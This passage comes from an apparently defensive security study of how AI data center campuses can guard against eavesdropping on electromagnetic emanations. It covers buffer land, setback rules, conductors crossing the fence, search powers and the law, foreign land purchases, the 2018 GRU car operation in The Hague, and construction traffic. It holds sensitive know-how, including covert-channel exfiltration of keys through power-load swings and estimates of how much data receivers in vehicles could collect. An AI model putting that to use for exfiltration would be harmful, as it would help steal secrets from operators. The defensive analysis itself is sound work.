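The three area measurements do not cover New Carlisle or Colossus 2, but each campus's power capacity gives a rough idea of the land it would need. If their halls take up as much floor space per megawatt as the eight at Abilene, keeping every hall 500 metres from outsiders would require about 600 acres at New Carlisle and about 650 at Colossus 2 in the best possible layout.

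Federal reservations are much larger. The Savannah River Site in South Carolina, one of four places the US Department of Energy chose in 2025 for possible AI data centers, covers about 310 square miles. A 10-kilometre buffer around the 500-metre hall would take up 129 square miles. Even there, the stand-off distance would depend on where public roads run and which contractors have access.

### What setback rules are for

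Local zoning rules set minimum distances, or setbacks, between a data center and its surroundings. A primer from the US National Association of Counties, NACo (2026), puts the typical setback at 200 to 500 feet (61 to 152 metres) from residential property. It also lists larger setbacks, sound-absorbing structures and earth banks as ways to meet noise limits. A developer can therefore meet a noise limit by building a sound barrier instead of moving the hall farther from the boundary.

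Many setbacks are shorter than 100 metres. Henry County, Virginia, requires a front setback of at least 100 feet (30 metres), and its planning director considers the county's data center rules stricter than those of other Virginia localities, according to Cardinal News' *Stricter data center regulations approved in Henry County* (2026). In Indiana, Rush County (2026) requires a setback of 200 feet (61 metres) next to homes for its smallest class of data center. The county also limits noise at the property line to 60 decibels by day and 45 at night.

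Fairfax County, Virginia, requires 200 feet between a data center and the lot line of a neighbouring home, but 300 feet for equipment such as backup generators, according to Data Center Frontier's *Northern Virginia's Fairfax County Tightens Data Center Rules*. Requiring a larger setback for equipment makes sense for noise but not for emanations, because it allows the halls, where the sensitive data is, to be closer to the boundary than the generators.

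Other counties have adopted or proposed longer distances. DeKalb County, Georgia's proposed *Data Center Text Amendment* would require 500 feet from residentially zoned land and 750 feet (229 metres) from county parks and trails. The parks rule is unusual because it covers public places where nobody lives. In Illinois, Sangamon County's *Data Centers* requires 150 feet (46 metres) from the outer property lines. It also requires 750 feet from homes for buildings up to 25 feet tall and 30 times the building's height for taller ones, so a 40-foot hall needs 1,200 feet (366 metres). But the ordinance describes the 750 feet as running from the project's property line to the house, so the company may control none of the land in between.

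The largest figure comes from an advocacy group, the AI Now Institute. Its *Establish Setback Requirements* urges cities to require at least half a mile between a data center and residential property, to reduce noise and air pollution. A half-mile setback on every side of the 500-metre hall would take about 900 acres, and a radio signal would be 18 dB weaker at that distance than at 100 metres.

Residents and security staff both benefit from distance, so an operator that wants buffer land can offer it to the county as protection from noise. Residential setback rules don't guarantee that distance on rural sites, where the nearest neighbour may be a crop field or a road with no homes on it. NACo also notes that counties may reduce the setbacks between data centers that share a special district, so a competitor could build next door.

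### What siting standards are for

Data center standards also cover location, mainly to keep the machines running. TIA, the US telecommunications industry's standards body, says its TIA-942 standard sets minimum requirements for physical infrastructure, including site location, fire safety and security.

The British Standards Institution publishes *Information technology. Data centre facilities and infrastructures. Building construction*. This standard covers site selection and physical security "in support of availability", meaning continued operation. It leaves electromagnetic compatibility, the ability of equipment to work without disturbing other equipment, to other standards.

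Ballast (2007), in *Planning your data center from scratch*, explained the hazards behind BICSI-002, a design standard from an association of cabling specialists. She advised planners to avoid earthquake zones, flood plains, unstable soil, and land downstream of a dam or water tower, and to judge how far a building should be from the road by imagining a tanker of hazardous material exploding outside.

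That advice keeps sites some distance from roads, which also helps against receivers. But Ballast also preferred sites with two or more access roads and terrain that does not block satellite dishes or wireless equipment. Both preferences can work against the defender, because more roads can mean more places to park and open terrain gives a receiver a clearer path.

### Wires and pipes that cross the boundary

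A campus with 700 metres of open land on every side still has metal lines and pipes crossing its fence, and good engineering practice adds more. For reliability, Ballast recommended power from two substations, communications from two exchanges and gas from two feeds, with separate paths for the power and communications lines where possible. Town water and a sewer bring the total to eight crossings. A wide buffer does little to weaken a signal that travels along one of these lines or pipes.

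NSTISSC, the US committee responsible for the 1995 zone table, recommended a different treatment for each kind of conductor. For metal pipes and air ducts, the usual remedy is a section of non-conducting material at the edge of the inspectable space. Safety rules can limit this, since some materials are unsuitable for sprinklers or pressurised systems, and some metalwork must stay electrically bonded to the building.

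Communications lines are easier to treat. An optical isolator turns the electrical signal into light and back, which breaks the metal path. NSTISSC expected such devices to weaken unwanted signals by more than 120 dB. Optical fibre avoids the problem along its length, but some fibre cables contain a steel strengthening wire. NSTISSC wanted installers to treat these cables like metal lines if they carry sensitive data.

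If a filter or isolator is too close to the equipment, the line can pick up emanations again on the far side. For telephone lines, NSTISSC recommended placing it where the line leaves the inspectable space or the building. NSTISSC also warned that alarm systems can carry signals out. A large campus has many such systems, and the cameras and sensors that protect its fence often need cables running back towards the buildings.

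A long cable run inside the boundary also helps. At Hyperion, a line taking the shortest route out would travel at most about 800 metres inside the boundary, less than the 1,000 or 2,000 metres the Air Force requires before it relaxes its separation rules. A line running lengthwise through the site could qualify, but it would need more cable.

### The 100 kVA rule and a campus substation

NSTISSC's exemption from power-line filters requires an average load of at least 100 kilovolt-amperes (kVA) and a transformer within the inspectable space. Abilene easily meets the load condition. Baxtel lists two substations on the site, at 138 and 345 kilovolts. Whether they count as inspectable space depends on who controls them and how quickly the campus's guards can enter.

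NSTISSC gave no reason for the threshold. It may have relied on transformers to weaken fast signals, as well as on the masking effect of many machines.

A modern campus should contain fast signals better than a 1995 office did. Its power normally passes through several transformers, and often through battery-backed supplies that convert alternating current to direct current and back. NSTISSC expected this conversion to weaken escaping signals greatly. It did not consider filters an assured way to suppress emanations, and it found that filtering a whole facility at once was expensive and generally less effective than filtering each machine. An operator who skips filters at the substation therefore probably loses little protection.

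A transformer passes slow changes in load on to the line outside, because it has to draw more power when the machines behind it use more. A single machine is harder to detect on a larger campus, since an extra kilowatt is 1 percent of a 100 kVA load but only a millionth of a gigawatt. However, a synchronized training job could change a gigawatt load by 100 megawatts, or a tenth, which would be easy to measure on the line. If malicious software could use such changes to send one bit per second, sending a 256-bit key would take a little over four minutes.

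A conventional filter would not stop this, because it has to let the power through. Batteries that smooth the campus's demand and an alarm on unexplained swings in the workload would help more. The operator should also check who can read the utility's meters, because someone with access to detailed load records would not need a receiver near the campus.

The 1995 rule therefore reasonably allows a campus substation to omit filters. Generating all the power on site would remove the outside power line. Floodlight cites research showing that nearly 60 US data centers plan to build their own gas plants to avoid connecting to the grid. The developer of the Abilene campus says the plant there is only for backup, so the grid connection remains. A campus with no grid connection would still need a gas pipe through the fence, and the gas meter would follow the load more slowly than an electricity meter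 does.

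## Neighbouring property and the power to search it

Guards on a private campus have no right to enter a neighbouring barn, rented house or workshop. If they suspect there is a receiver inside, they can ask the occupier to let them look, call the police or go to court. The occupier can refuse, and the police and the court will want evidence, which is seldom available when the receiver is passive. A campus with only 100 metres of its own land could have several such buildings close enough for a patient listener to use.

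### Three kinds of control over land

A company that owns and occupies land has the legal authority that inspectable space requires, but owning only the surface may leave that authority incomplete. In Texas and many other states, one party can own the surface and another the oil and gas beneath it, and the mineral owner normally has a right to use as much of the surface as extraction reasonably requires. If an operator buys a buffer without its mineral rights, a drilling crew could set up there with vehicles and sheds that the operator's guards may not be allowed to open.

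A company can acquire limited rights over land without buying it. A lease gives the company possession for a fixed term. An easement lets it use someone else's land for a stated purpose, such as running a pipe. A restrictive covenant is a promise attached to the land, such as a promise never to build on it. An easement or covenant lets guards look inside a barn only if the document grants that right, and most don't. Covenants against antennas are also limited by a Federal Communications Commission rule that overrides most private restrictions on household satellite dishes up to a metre across.

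The third kind of control is the ability to call on the state. Police can enter a neighbour's building with the occupier's consent, with a warrant or in an emergency. To get a warrant, they have to show a judge probable cause.

| Operator's position | Can it find a receiver? | Can it remove one? | Is that legal authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns and occupies the land | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owns the land but has let it to a tenant | As the lease allows | As the lease allows | Only with a right of prompt entry |
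| Rents the land from a neighbour | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the lease ends |
| Holds an easement to inspect and remove | Yes | Yes | Yes, if entry is prompt |
| Holds a covenant against building | No | Only through a court | No |
| Can call the police | Only if they can lawfully enter | Only if they can lawfully seize it | Doubtful |

The last row is doubtful because police could in principle get a warrant for any barn in the United States, so a broad reading of the definition would make the whole country inspectable space. The U.S. Air Force did not go that far, but abroad it counted bases as inspectable where Americans had the authority to search together with the host nation's security staff. An operator could copy this by agreeing a response plan with the county sheriff. But the authority already exists on those bases, while a sheriff would have to obtain it for each barn and probably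 could not do so within the Air Force's one-hour limit.

### Whether it is a crime to listen from next door

No federal statute mentions compromising emanations by name, and no reported court decision appears to settle whether a private person may receive them from his own land. The closest law is the Wiretap Act, which makes it a crime to intentionally intercept a wire, oral or electronic communication. The U.S. Code's *§ 2510. Definitions* defines intercepting as acquiring the contents of a communication with a device. It is unclear whether a server's emanations count as a communication under the Act.

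*Eavesdropping on the Compromising Emanations of Electronic Equipment* (Seline, 1991) imagines an eavesdropper who reads the word processor of a senior partner in a mergers firm from its emanations and then invests in the stock market. Setting securities law aside, Seline found no crime under the Communications Act of 1934, the Wiretap Act of 1968 or the 1986 amendments that extended it to computer data. A rough draft on the same subject, *Eavesdropping On the Electromagnetic Emanations of Digital Equipment* (1993), gives the reason more plainly. The word "communications" implies that someone is trying to communicate, and no one is trying to communicate through a machine's leaked emanations.

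The text of the Act leaves room to disagree. Congress defined an electronic communication as a transfer of "signs, signals, writing, images, sounds, data, or intelligence of any nature" by wire, radio or a similar system that affects interstate commerce. Seline himself thought this so broad that it might cover a person reading a neon sign. Whether the Act applies may depend on which part of the machine leaks. Two servers that exchange data during a training run are communicating in an ordinary sense, so someone who recovers that traffic from a cable's radio leakage has arguably intercepted it. That argument is harder to make about leakage from a chip multiplying numbers, because the chip is not sending them to anyone.

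The nearest cases concern keyloggers, which are devices or programs that record what someone types. In *United States v. Ropp* (2004), a federal trial court in California dismissed a wiretap charge over a device fitted between a keyboard and its computer, because the signals it recorded travelled only inside a system that did not affect interstate commerce. In *Potter v. Havlicek* (2007), a federal trial court in Ohio disagreed with that reasoning. Neither decision binds other courts. A prosecutor could more easily show an effect on interstate commerce for a network that trains a commercial AI model than for one keyboard cable.

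Even if an emanation is a communication, the listener might claim an exemption. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual* lists one for electronic communications that are "readily accessible to the general public". For radio communications, Congress defined this phrase to cover, broadly, signals that are not scrambled or encrypted, which would include most emanations. Google relied on the exemption after its Street View cars collected data from unencrypted home Wi-Fi networks, but it lost. According to Willamette Law Online's *Joffe v. Google, Inc* (2013), the Ninth Circuit held that a "radio communication" is predominantly auditory and broadcast, which Wi-Fi data is not.

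A server's emanations are not auditory broadcasts either, so on this reasoning the technical definition would not help the listener. But the court covers only western states, and it later narrowed its ruling. EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, describes the first opinion, from September 2013, which also held that Wi-Fi data is not readily accessible in the ordinary sense of the words. The court dropped that holding in its amended opinion that December. And Google's cars had collected messages that people meant to send, so the case does not affect Seline's main point.

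In a covert channel, the attacker's own software deliberately sends the signal, and the person in the barn is the intended recipient. The Wiretap Act normally lets a party to a communication receive it, unless the purpose is to commit another crime or a civil wrong. Prosecutors would have a simpler case under the computer fraud statute, because planting the software is an offence wherever the receiver is. The Wiretap Act also protects private speech, so a hidden microphone that picks up engineers talking could break the law, while one that records only fan noise might not.

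Seline reports that England's Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law, thought in 1988 that reading a screen from its radiation was probably not an offence. Canada made it a crime in 1985 to use an electromagnetic device to intercept the functions of a computer system, although the wording is unclear, according to the 1993 draft. Seline opposed a similar ban in the United States because nobody can detect a passive listener, so he argued that a ban would deter only the timid and give everyone else a false sense of safety. That argument is weaker for a campus with a known boundary, where a search can find a receiver even if no instrument can detect it, and a clear offence would give police a reason to ask for a search warrant.

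The law is no clearer when the government does the listening. Pfefferkorn (2017), in *Everything Radiates*, finds that the Supreme Court's decisions on the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, give no predictable guidance on police use of emanations. She starts from *Kyllo v. United States*, in which the Court treated pointing a thermal camera at a home as a search. The Fourth Amendment also applies to police who scan a farmhouse to protect a campus. It does not bind private guards who act only for the company, but it may if they work on behalf of the police.

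### Trade secret law reaches past the fence

Operators have a stronger claim under trade secret law, which can apply to a spy who never trespasses. In March 1969, two photographers flew over a half-built DuPont chemical plant in Beaumont, Texas, and took 16 pictures for a client they refused to name. DuPont feared that the pictures would reveal its secret process for making methanol. The photographers argued that they had stayed in public airspace, broken no law and breached no confidence. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument in *E. I. du Pont deNemours & Co. v. Christopher* (1970, reproduced by WIPO). It held that aerial photography was an "improper means" of discovering the secret and that Texas law did not require the owner to build "an impenetrable fortress".

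A person who records a data hall from a rented barn is in much the same position as the photographers. The Fifth Circuit covers Texas and Louisiana, where the Abilene and Hyperion campuses are. Federal law now supports the same conclusion, because the definition of improper means in the U.S. Code (2021) includes "espionage through electronic or other means". But the definition also excludes lawful means of acquisition, so a listener could argue, circularly, that reception is not improper because no statute forbids it and it is therefore lawful.

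The owner must also have taken reasonable precautions. The judges did not expect DuPont to put a roof over its building site, because it would have cost an enormous sum to stop a simple trick, and they wanted to protect owners from spying that owners could not have anticipated or prevented. Operators can now anticipate spying through emanations. An operator that knows about published covert-channel tests and leaves its halls unshielded, with a rented house 60 metres away, would find it harder than DuPont did to show that it took reasonable precautions. Buffer land, patrol records and shielding could all be evidence of such precautions, even if none of them kept the receiver out.

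A civil suit can also force a neighbour to disclose information. DuPont traced the aircraft to the photographers within a day, and the trial court later ordered them to identify their client. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company can ask a federal judge to have officers seize property without warning the person who holds it. The judge may agree only in extraordinary circumstances, and the company must already be able to describe the property and its location. This is the closest a private operator comes to being able to remove a receiver from someone else's land, but it doesn't allow the operator to search for one.

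Anyone caught could also face prosecution under the Economic Espionage Act. The text on GovInfo covers copying or transmitting a trade secret without authorization, and attempting to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* gives the maximum prison term as 15 years when the theft benefits a foreign entity and 10 years when it is for money. A prosecutor would have to show that the emanation carried a trade secret and that the defendant knew what he was taking, but not that the emanation was a communication. The 15-year maximum is a serious deterrent to a hired local but less of one to an intelligence officer who can leave the country.

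### Nuclear plants and federal land

At every US nuclear power plant, the licensee has much stronger powers over a zone around the reactor. In 10 CFR 100.3, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines a reactor's exclusion area as the surrounding land where the licensee can "determine all activities", including the removal of people and property. The licensee does not have to own all of this land, but it must prove its authority over it before it can build. Commission staff accept full ownership, including mineral rights, as proof, and they examine leases and easements case by case.

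A highway, railway or waterway may cross the exclusion area if it is not too close to the reactor and the licensee has arranged to control traffic in an emergency. People normally may not live there, and the licensee must be able to move out anyone who does readily. The Commission sizes the area by the radiation dose that someone at its edge might receive in the worst two hours of an accident. Its staff have found that 0.4 miles (about 640 metres) is usually enough. In open air, a radio signal would be 16 dB weaker at that distance than at 100 metres.

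The wording would suit a receiver exclusion zone, but the purpose differs. An emergency plan works if traffic stops after the alarm, whereas a receiver in a passing or parked vehicle can operate on an ordinary day. The licensee also has no duty to search the area for small devices. An AI operator could still adopt the main requirement that one party hold documented authority over every parcel before sensitive work begins. Building beside a reactor does not give an AI operator that authority. Amazon's campus in Pennsylvania adjoins the Susquehanna nuclear plant, but the plant licensee controls the exclusion area.

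Federal reservations come closer to what the Air Force had in mind. The US Department of Energy has its own trespass rules under the Atomic Energy Act. Entering a fenced site without permission carries up to a year in prison, and the department's guards can make arrests. Anyone who enters a military base for an unlawful purpose, or returns after an officer has ordered them out, faces up to six months in prison. Some of this land is open to AI developers, including the four Department of Energy sites and about 3,100 acres on five bases that the Air Force offered in 2025.

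A developer that leases such land does not automatically get all of this protection. The Department of Energy's trespass rules apply only where it has formally designated the site and put up notices, so a parcel outside the old security fence might need a new designation. The lease must also reserve a right of prompt entry for whoever does the searching. These powers stop at the edge of the reservation, so a barn across the road from Savannah River is as protected from search as one across the road from Abilene, although the Savannah River barn could be miles from the nearest rack.

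### Foreign buyers and tenants

Governments can also control who occupies neighbouring property. On ODNI's TEMPEST form, applicants map foreign-held areas within 100 metres. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, can review a foreign person's purchase or lease of land within a mile of many listed military installations, and within 100 miles of some. A mile is 16 times ODNI's distance, which adds 24 dB of signal loss in open air. If CFIUS finds a risk that it cannot reduce by agreement, the president can block the deal or order a sale.

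In May 2024, President Biden ordered MineOne, a company majority-owned by Chinese nationals, to sell its land in Cheyenne, Wyoming. MineOne had bought the land in June 2022 and built a cryptocurrency mine there, within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which operates nuclear missiles. The order cited the site's proximity to the base and the presence of foreign-made equipment that could assist in spying, though it did not allege that anyone had spied. The company had 90 days to remove the equipment and 120 days to sell the land.

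The New York Times reported in October 2023 that a Microsoft threat team had warned CFIUS in August 2022 about the mine, which was next to a Microsoft data center that supported the Pentagon. The order came about 21 months after the warning, and a receiver can collect a great deal in that time. A cryptocurrency mine is also hard to inspect from outside, because an extra rack of equipment looks ordinary in a building full of computers, cables and fans. The legal basis for the order was the mine's proximity to the missile base, and its proximity to Microsoft's servers would not have been enough.

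That limit comes from the statute, which gives CFIUS power over real estate near ports, airports and sensitive federal property, but does not list private AI campuses. Some campuses are covered anyway because they happen to be near a listed military installation. In 2023 the Treasury added Dyess Air Force Base, in Abilene, to the list of installations with a 100-mile radius, so CFIUS can review many foreign land purchases around the Stargate campus. When it reviews a purchase, it can consider any risk to national security, including a risk to the campus. But real estate filings are voluntary, and the rules exempt single homes and, in the wider radius, most land in built-up areas. CFIUS can separately review a foreign takeover of an existing US business anywhere, which would cover a workshop next to a campus but not a rented farmhouse.

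State laws fill some of the gap. Since September 2025, Texas has barred governments, companies and many individuals tied to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia from acquiring land anywhere in the state. The ban covers leases of a year or more, but not shorter ones. Florida's 2023 law restricts certain foreign buyers within 10 miles of military installations and listed kinds of critical infrastructure. Its list included power plants but not data centers, so a Florida campus might be protected only if it has a power plant on its site.

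As of late 2026, no federal rule appears to create a restricted zone around a private AI campus specifically because it is one. The existing rules also depend on the nationality of the property's owner or tenant, so they would not cover an intelligence service that pays a local resident to keep a receiver in a shed, because the service has neither bought nor leased the property. An operator would do better to watch every change of ownership and tenancy near its data halls, whoever the buyer or tenant is, and report unusual ones early, as Microsoft did.

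### Buying out the neighbours

Buying a neighbour's property is the surest way to gain the right to search it, and some owners want to sell. The rancher beside the Abilene campus tried to sell her house but found no buyer. In Prince William County, Virginia, owners along a rural road asked the county to rezone their land so they could sell it to data center developers. The county approved the Digital Gateway project, on about 2,100 acres, in December 2023. Other residents objected to the loss of countryside beside a Civil War battlefield and sued, and in August 2025 a judge voided the rezoning because the county had not given proper public notice.

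Public authorities can push out residents who would rather stay. In 2018 the village of Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, declared a large area "blighted" to clear it for a factory planned by the electronics maker Foxconn. The village bought and demolished dozens of houses under the threat of compulsory purchase. Residents protested that there was nothing wrong with their homes, and one couple stayed for years after their neighbours had left. Foxconn built far less than it had promised, and Microsoft later bought much of the land for its Fairwater AI data center, which now includes land that families left to make way for the factory.

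A company has no power of its own to compel a sale, so one owner's refusal can undo a costly buffer. Suppose an operator buys everything within a kilometre of a hall except one house 300 metres away. The stand-off distance is then 300 metres, and a signal reaching the house is about 10 dB stronger than one at the intended boundary. The operator could shield the wall that faces the house or move the sensitive racks to the far side of the hall. Either option causes less resentment and may cost less than paying the last owner's price.

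A wider buffer also gives the guards more to do. The longer boundary probably touches more properties, and the land inside needs patrols too. Once a family moves out of a farmhouse, they are no longer there to notice a strange van in the yard, so the empty house is a good hiding place until someone demolishes it or checks it regularly.

For many farms, buying the land and leasing it back to the farmer may suit both sides better than a clearance. The farmer keeps working the land, and the lease gives the operator a right to inspect fields, barns and machinery immediately. Where an owner will not sell, the operator can offer to pay for an inspection easement instead. Some families will refuse to have guards in their sheds at any price, and searching the house raises a harder privacy question than searching the barn. If the lease excludes the house from inspection, the operator has to treat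 it as a possible receiver site and measure the stand-off distance from there.

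## Public roads, parked vehicles and traffic inside the fence

An operator that has bought or leased every farm around its data halls still doesn't control the public roads. Anyone may drive on them, and no lease or inspection easement gives guards the right to open a van parked on the verge. The operator also admits thousands of vehicles inside the fence whenever it builds another hall.

### What a vehicle offers a listener

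A vehicle can power and hide a receiver without looking out of place. A receiver and computer that together draw 30 watts would use half the charge of a normal car battery in about ten hours. An electric van with a 60 kilowatt-hour battery could run them for four weeks on a third of its charge. Windows and plastic panels let radio waves through, so a directional antenna like Kuhn's can be hidden inside. Delivery vans, utility lorries and farm pickups stop on rural roads every day and attract little attention.

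A listener in a vehicle can get only as close as the road allows. The vehicle's antenna is also near the ground, where signals can fade faster than the inverse-square law predicts. Embankments and other vehicles can block the signal, and engines, power lines and the vehicle's own electronics add noise. On a quiet road, a van parked for hours may also attract attention.

On a power-limited link, where listening time can make up for distance, a receiver driven past the rack on a straight road at speed v collects as much as one parked at the road's closest point for a time of πd/v, where d is the distance from that point to the rack. At 80 kilometres an hour and 100 metres, that is 14 seconds.

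The table compares three vehicles at that distance, for a slow link and a fast one. The slow rate is the rate at which Shen and colleagues received data at 137 metres. The fast rate is the theoretical maximum for a source radiating at the US legal limit behind a wall that blocks 20 dB.

| Vehicle, 100 m from the rack | Listening time | At 1.25 bits/s | At 200 kilobits/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car that passes once | 14 seconds | 18 bits | 350 kilobytes |
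| Van parked for a working day | 8 hours | 4.5 kilobytes | 720 megabytes |
| Vehicle that parks every working day for a year | 2,000 hours | 1.1 megabytes | 180 gigabytes |

On the slow link, a passing car cannot collect one 256-bit key, while the parked van could collect about 140. On the fast link, a car could collect thousands of keys in a single pass. No vehicle in the table collects a terabyte of weights, although the one that returns daily would collect almost a fifth of that amount in a year.

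A car that parks near the fence every day should worry a defender most. It collects far more signal than the other vehicles, and guards soon stop noticing a car they see every morning. A commuter who only drives past, twice each working day, collects about two hours of signal in a year.

### The Hague, April 2018

Officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, used a hired car in this way against the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW was then dealing with the use of chemical weapons in Syria and the poisoning of a former GRU officer in England.

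The fullest account is the indictment in *United States of America v. Aleksei Sergeyevich Morenets*, filed in the US District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania. According to the indictment, four officers travelled to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports on April 10 and checked into a hotel next to the OPCW. The next day, two of them rented a car and assembled equipment in its boot. On April 13 the team parked beside the OPCW's property with the boot facing the headquarters, hid the antenna under a jacket and switched the equipment on. They could control it from a laptop or over a 4G connection, so nobody had to stay in the car.

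Dutch defence intelligence intervened that day and escorted the officers out of the country within hours, according to the defence minister's letter to parliament, *Disruption of a GRU cyber operation in The Hague* (Dutch Ministry of Defence, 2018). Investigators found that the equipment the officers left behind had already been used in Brazil, Switzerland and Malaysia. The four also had train tickets to Bern for April 17. American prosecutors allege that their next target was a Swiss laboratory that worked for the OPCW.

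Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the accusations as "big fantasies", according to DutchNews.nl (2018), and said the men were technical experts sent to test the cyber security of Russian diplomatic missions. No court has tried the case, and the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* includes the usual reminder that charges are only accusations.

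The team was after Wi-Fi, which is a far easier target than unintended emanations because the equipment transmits on purpose. European rules allow an access point in the common 2.4 GHz band to radiate 100 milliwatts, about 330,000 times the power of a source at the US legal limit for unintended emissions. In open air, a receiver could pick up the stronger signal from almost 600 times as far away. Unlike a passive receiver, the GRU's equipment could also manipulate Wi-Fi traffic, which required it to transmit signals that a defender could detect. The case therefore does not show how far away a car could usefully receive emanations from a server.

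Prosecutors allege that GRU teams travelled to their targets when remote hacking had failed or had not given them enough access. A well-kept air gap puts an attacker in the same position, so it may lead an intelligence service to send people.

The case also weakens the U.S. Air Force's assumption that a spy's manager would hardly ever risk a trained officer close to a target. *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* (2018), an analysis on an intelligence blog, points out that one officer's laptop still held a list of the Wi-Fi networks it had joined on earlier missions, and explains this by saying that the GRU did not consider such operations very risky. The officers were sent home without further punishment. The Air Force's assumption was about military bases, though, and a private campus beside a public road is closer to the OPCW's situation.

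Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'* reports that Dutch intelligence watched the men while they scouted the area, and the Dutch service also had British help. The official accounts do not mention guards noticing a suspicious car. A company's security staff would have to find the same car without knowing who had hired it.

### American doubts about the threat at home

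In 1994 the US Joint Security Commission, which reviewed security rules for the Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence, concluded that the TEMPEST threat inside the United States was minimal. Many agencies had already begun to waive TEMPEST protections there. They reasoned that a foreign government would probably not risk such an operation on territory it did not control, and that an eavesdropper would need great expertise, a position near the target and much time.

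Cost was a major reason for this judgement. GAO's *DOD Tempest Protection* (1986), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, had already found the countermeasures very expensive. The commission described an aerospace company whose renovation bill doubled to $3 million to prevent two secret American programmes from picking up each other's emanations. It recommended that agencies use no TEMPEST countermeasures within the United States unless they had specific evidence of a threat and the head of the department or agency approved.

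The commission was probably right about two secret programmes in one building. But its broader conclusion rested on a lack of known cases, and a van with a passive receiver leaves no trace after it drives away. A rule that waits for specific evidence also depends on a system that can supply it, and the commission itself complained about the threat information that agencies received. One Defense Department manager waited 18 months to be told that foreign interest in his technology was low. Six months before that answer, another part of the department had told him that a foreign service was aggressively targeting it.

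The commission's argument about time is also weaker for an AI campus. Jaikaran and Benson note that fixed sensors have become less attractive to spies because mobile computing keeps the target moving. Racks in a data hall stay in one place for years, and a vehicle that belongs on the site can remain near them for that long.

Later evidence has not settled the matter. In a March 2026 letter, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown asked GAO for its first review of the subject since 1986. They warned that adversaries could use emanations to steal strategically important technology from American companies, but they cited no incident. TechSpot's *Lawmakers launch probe into hidden "eavesdropping" risks in modern computers* reports that Wyden has not said whether classified information prompted the request. There still appears to be no public case of a foreign service collecting computer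 emanations from a vehicle in the United States, which is a good reason for an operator to start with the cheap precautions.

### Why armies are keeping cars away

Some armed forces now restrict cars at their sites because they worry about the cars' own sensors. In February 2026 Poland's general staff banned Chinese-made vehicles from all protected military sites, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland bans Chinese cars from military bases* (2026). Other private cars that can record their position, images or sound may enter only with those functions switched off. The fear is that Chinese manufacturers could share the recordings with their government, the Associated Press reported in *Polish army bans Chinese vehicles from military premises* (2026). TVP Info's *Sztab Generalny Wojska Polskiego walczy z urządzeniami szpiegowskimi w chińskich autach* adds that cameras and laser scanners could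 map a base in three dimensions and track the movements of units.

Britain has no such national ban. In *China*, a written answer to a parliamentary question about electric vehicles, defence minister Coaker (2025) says there are no centrally mandated restrictions on Chinese-made vehicles. Individual sites may be stricter, a minister confirmed in a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *British Military Equipment*. Auto Express' *Chinese EVs banned from UK military sites over spying concerns* cites unnamed sources who said that staff at RAF Wyton, an intelligence base, had to park at least two miles away if their cars had Chinese components. Forces News' *MOD warning stickers have been spotted in some electric vehicles* reports that stickers in some of the Ministry of Defence's own electric vehicles warn staff not to connect official devices or hold sensitive conversations inside.

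The United States has instead banned the sale of vehicle connectivity systems linked to China or Russia, according to The Record's *Poland bans Chinese-made cars from entering military sites*.

None of these accounts mentions the reception of emanations, and the rules would do little to prevent it, because a driver could switch off every camera in a German car and still have a receiver in the boot. Vehicle passes and a minimum parking distance would still be useful to an AI company, which can impose them on employees and contractors but not on the public. Bejda (2026), a state secretary in the Polish defence ministry, told parliament that a site's security organiser decides whether to issue a vehicle pass and is not obliged to. A parking distance of two miles is 32 times the 100-metre boundary of the widest American zone, so it would weaken a radio signal by a further 30 dB in open air.

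### Building beside a working hall

Large campuses open in phases. Abilene's ninth data center, for example, is due to join halls already running. When Meta announced its Louisiana campus, it expected 5,000 construction workers at the peak. Most workers on a rural site drive there, and lorries deliver concrete, steel, cable and machinery throughout the day.

During construction, the land between a working hall and the property line may offer no protection, because the nearest place for an outsider's receiver may be a contractor's trailer. If a hall has 700 metres of company land on every side and a trailer stands 20 metres from its wall, a signal from the hall is 31 dB stronger at the trailer than at the property line.

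A contractor's trailer inside the fence is a better receiver platform than a van on the road. It has mains power, stays for months, and normally contains antennas, computers and locked cabinets. The operator knows the main contractor but may know little about a subcontractor's newly arrived crew. A foreign intelligence service could pay someone who already has a gate pass instead of smuggling in an officer.

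The operator can make consent to a search a condition of entry for every vehicle and trailer, which it cannot do on a public road, but the number of vehicles makes searching them difficult. If 3,000 vehicles arrive each morning and guards spend two minutes on each, the searches take 100 hours of staff time a day, and a two-minute search would probably miss a receiver behind a panel.

### Separating construction from computing

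A second fence between the working halls and the construction site would restore some of the distance. Around a hall 500 metres on a side, a fence 200 metres out would be about 3.3 kilometres long and, at an assumed $50 a foot, cost a little over half a million dollars. Moving the nearest trailer from 20 metres to 200 weakens its signal by 20 dB, so the fence is one of the cheapest improvements available. Finding the space is harder, because contractors want their trailers and materials close to the work, and the next hall may be less than 200 metres away.

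The order of construction can help keep builders away from sensitive work. Hyperion's long, narrow shape would allow Meta to run halls at one end while crews built several kilometres away at the other. On a compact site, the operator can keep its most sensitive work in the hall farthest from the builders, or delay that work until they have left the neighbouring plot. Delay could be very expensive if it left accelerators idle, but much less so if the hall ran ordinary customer workloads in the meantime.

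Remote parking moves workers' cars out of range. The land is cheap, since 3,000 cars need about 22 acres, or $220,000 at $10,000 an acre. Paying workers for the bus ride costs much more. If the ride adds half an hour to the paid day of 5,000 workers, at an assumed $50 an hour, it costs about $31 million over a year of 250 working days. That is more than twice the $12 million estimate for widening a hall's buffer from 100 metres to a kilometre. An operator could limit the cost by banning cars only from the strip nearest the working halls. Remote parking also doesn't stop workers from carrying an antenna in a bag, and Xiao and colleagues' antenna fitted in a backpack.

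The operator can set up a transfer yard away from the halls, where outside drivers leave deliveries for the campus's own vehicles to collect. This keeps unfamiliar lorries away from the racks, but adds handling, delay and a risk of damage to heavy equipment. It suits pallets and server cabinets better than wet concrete, which has to be poured soon after mixing. Guards still have to check the loads, because a receiver can be in a crate as well as in a lorry's cab.

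### Changing the road

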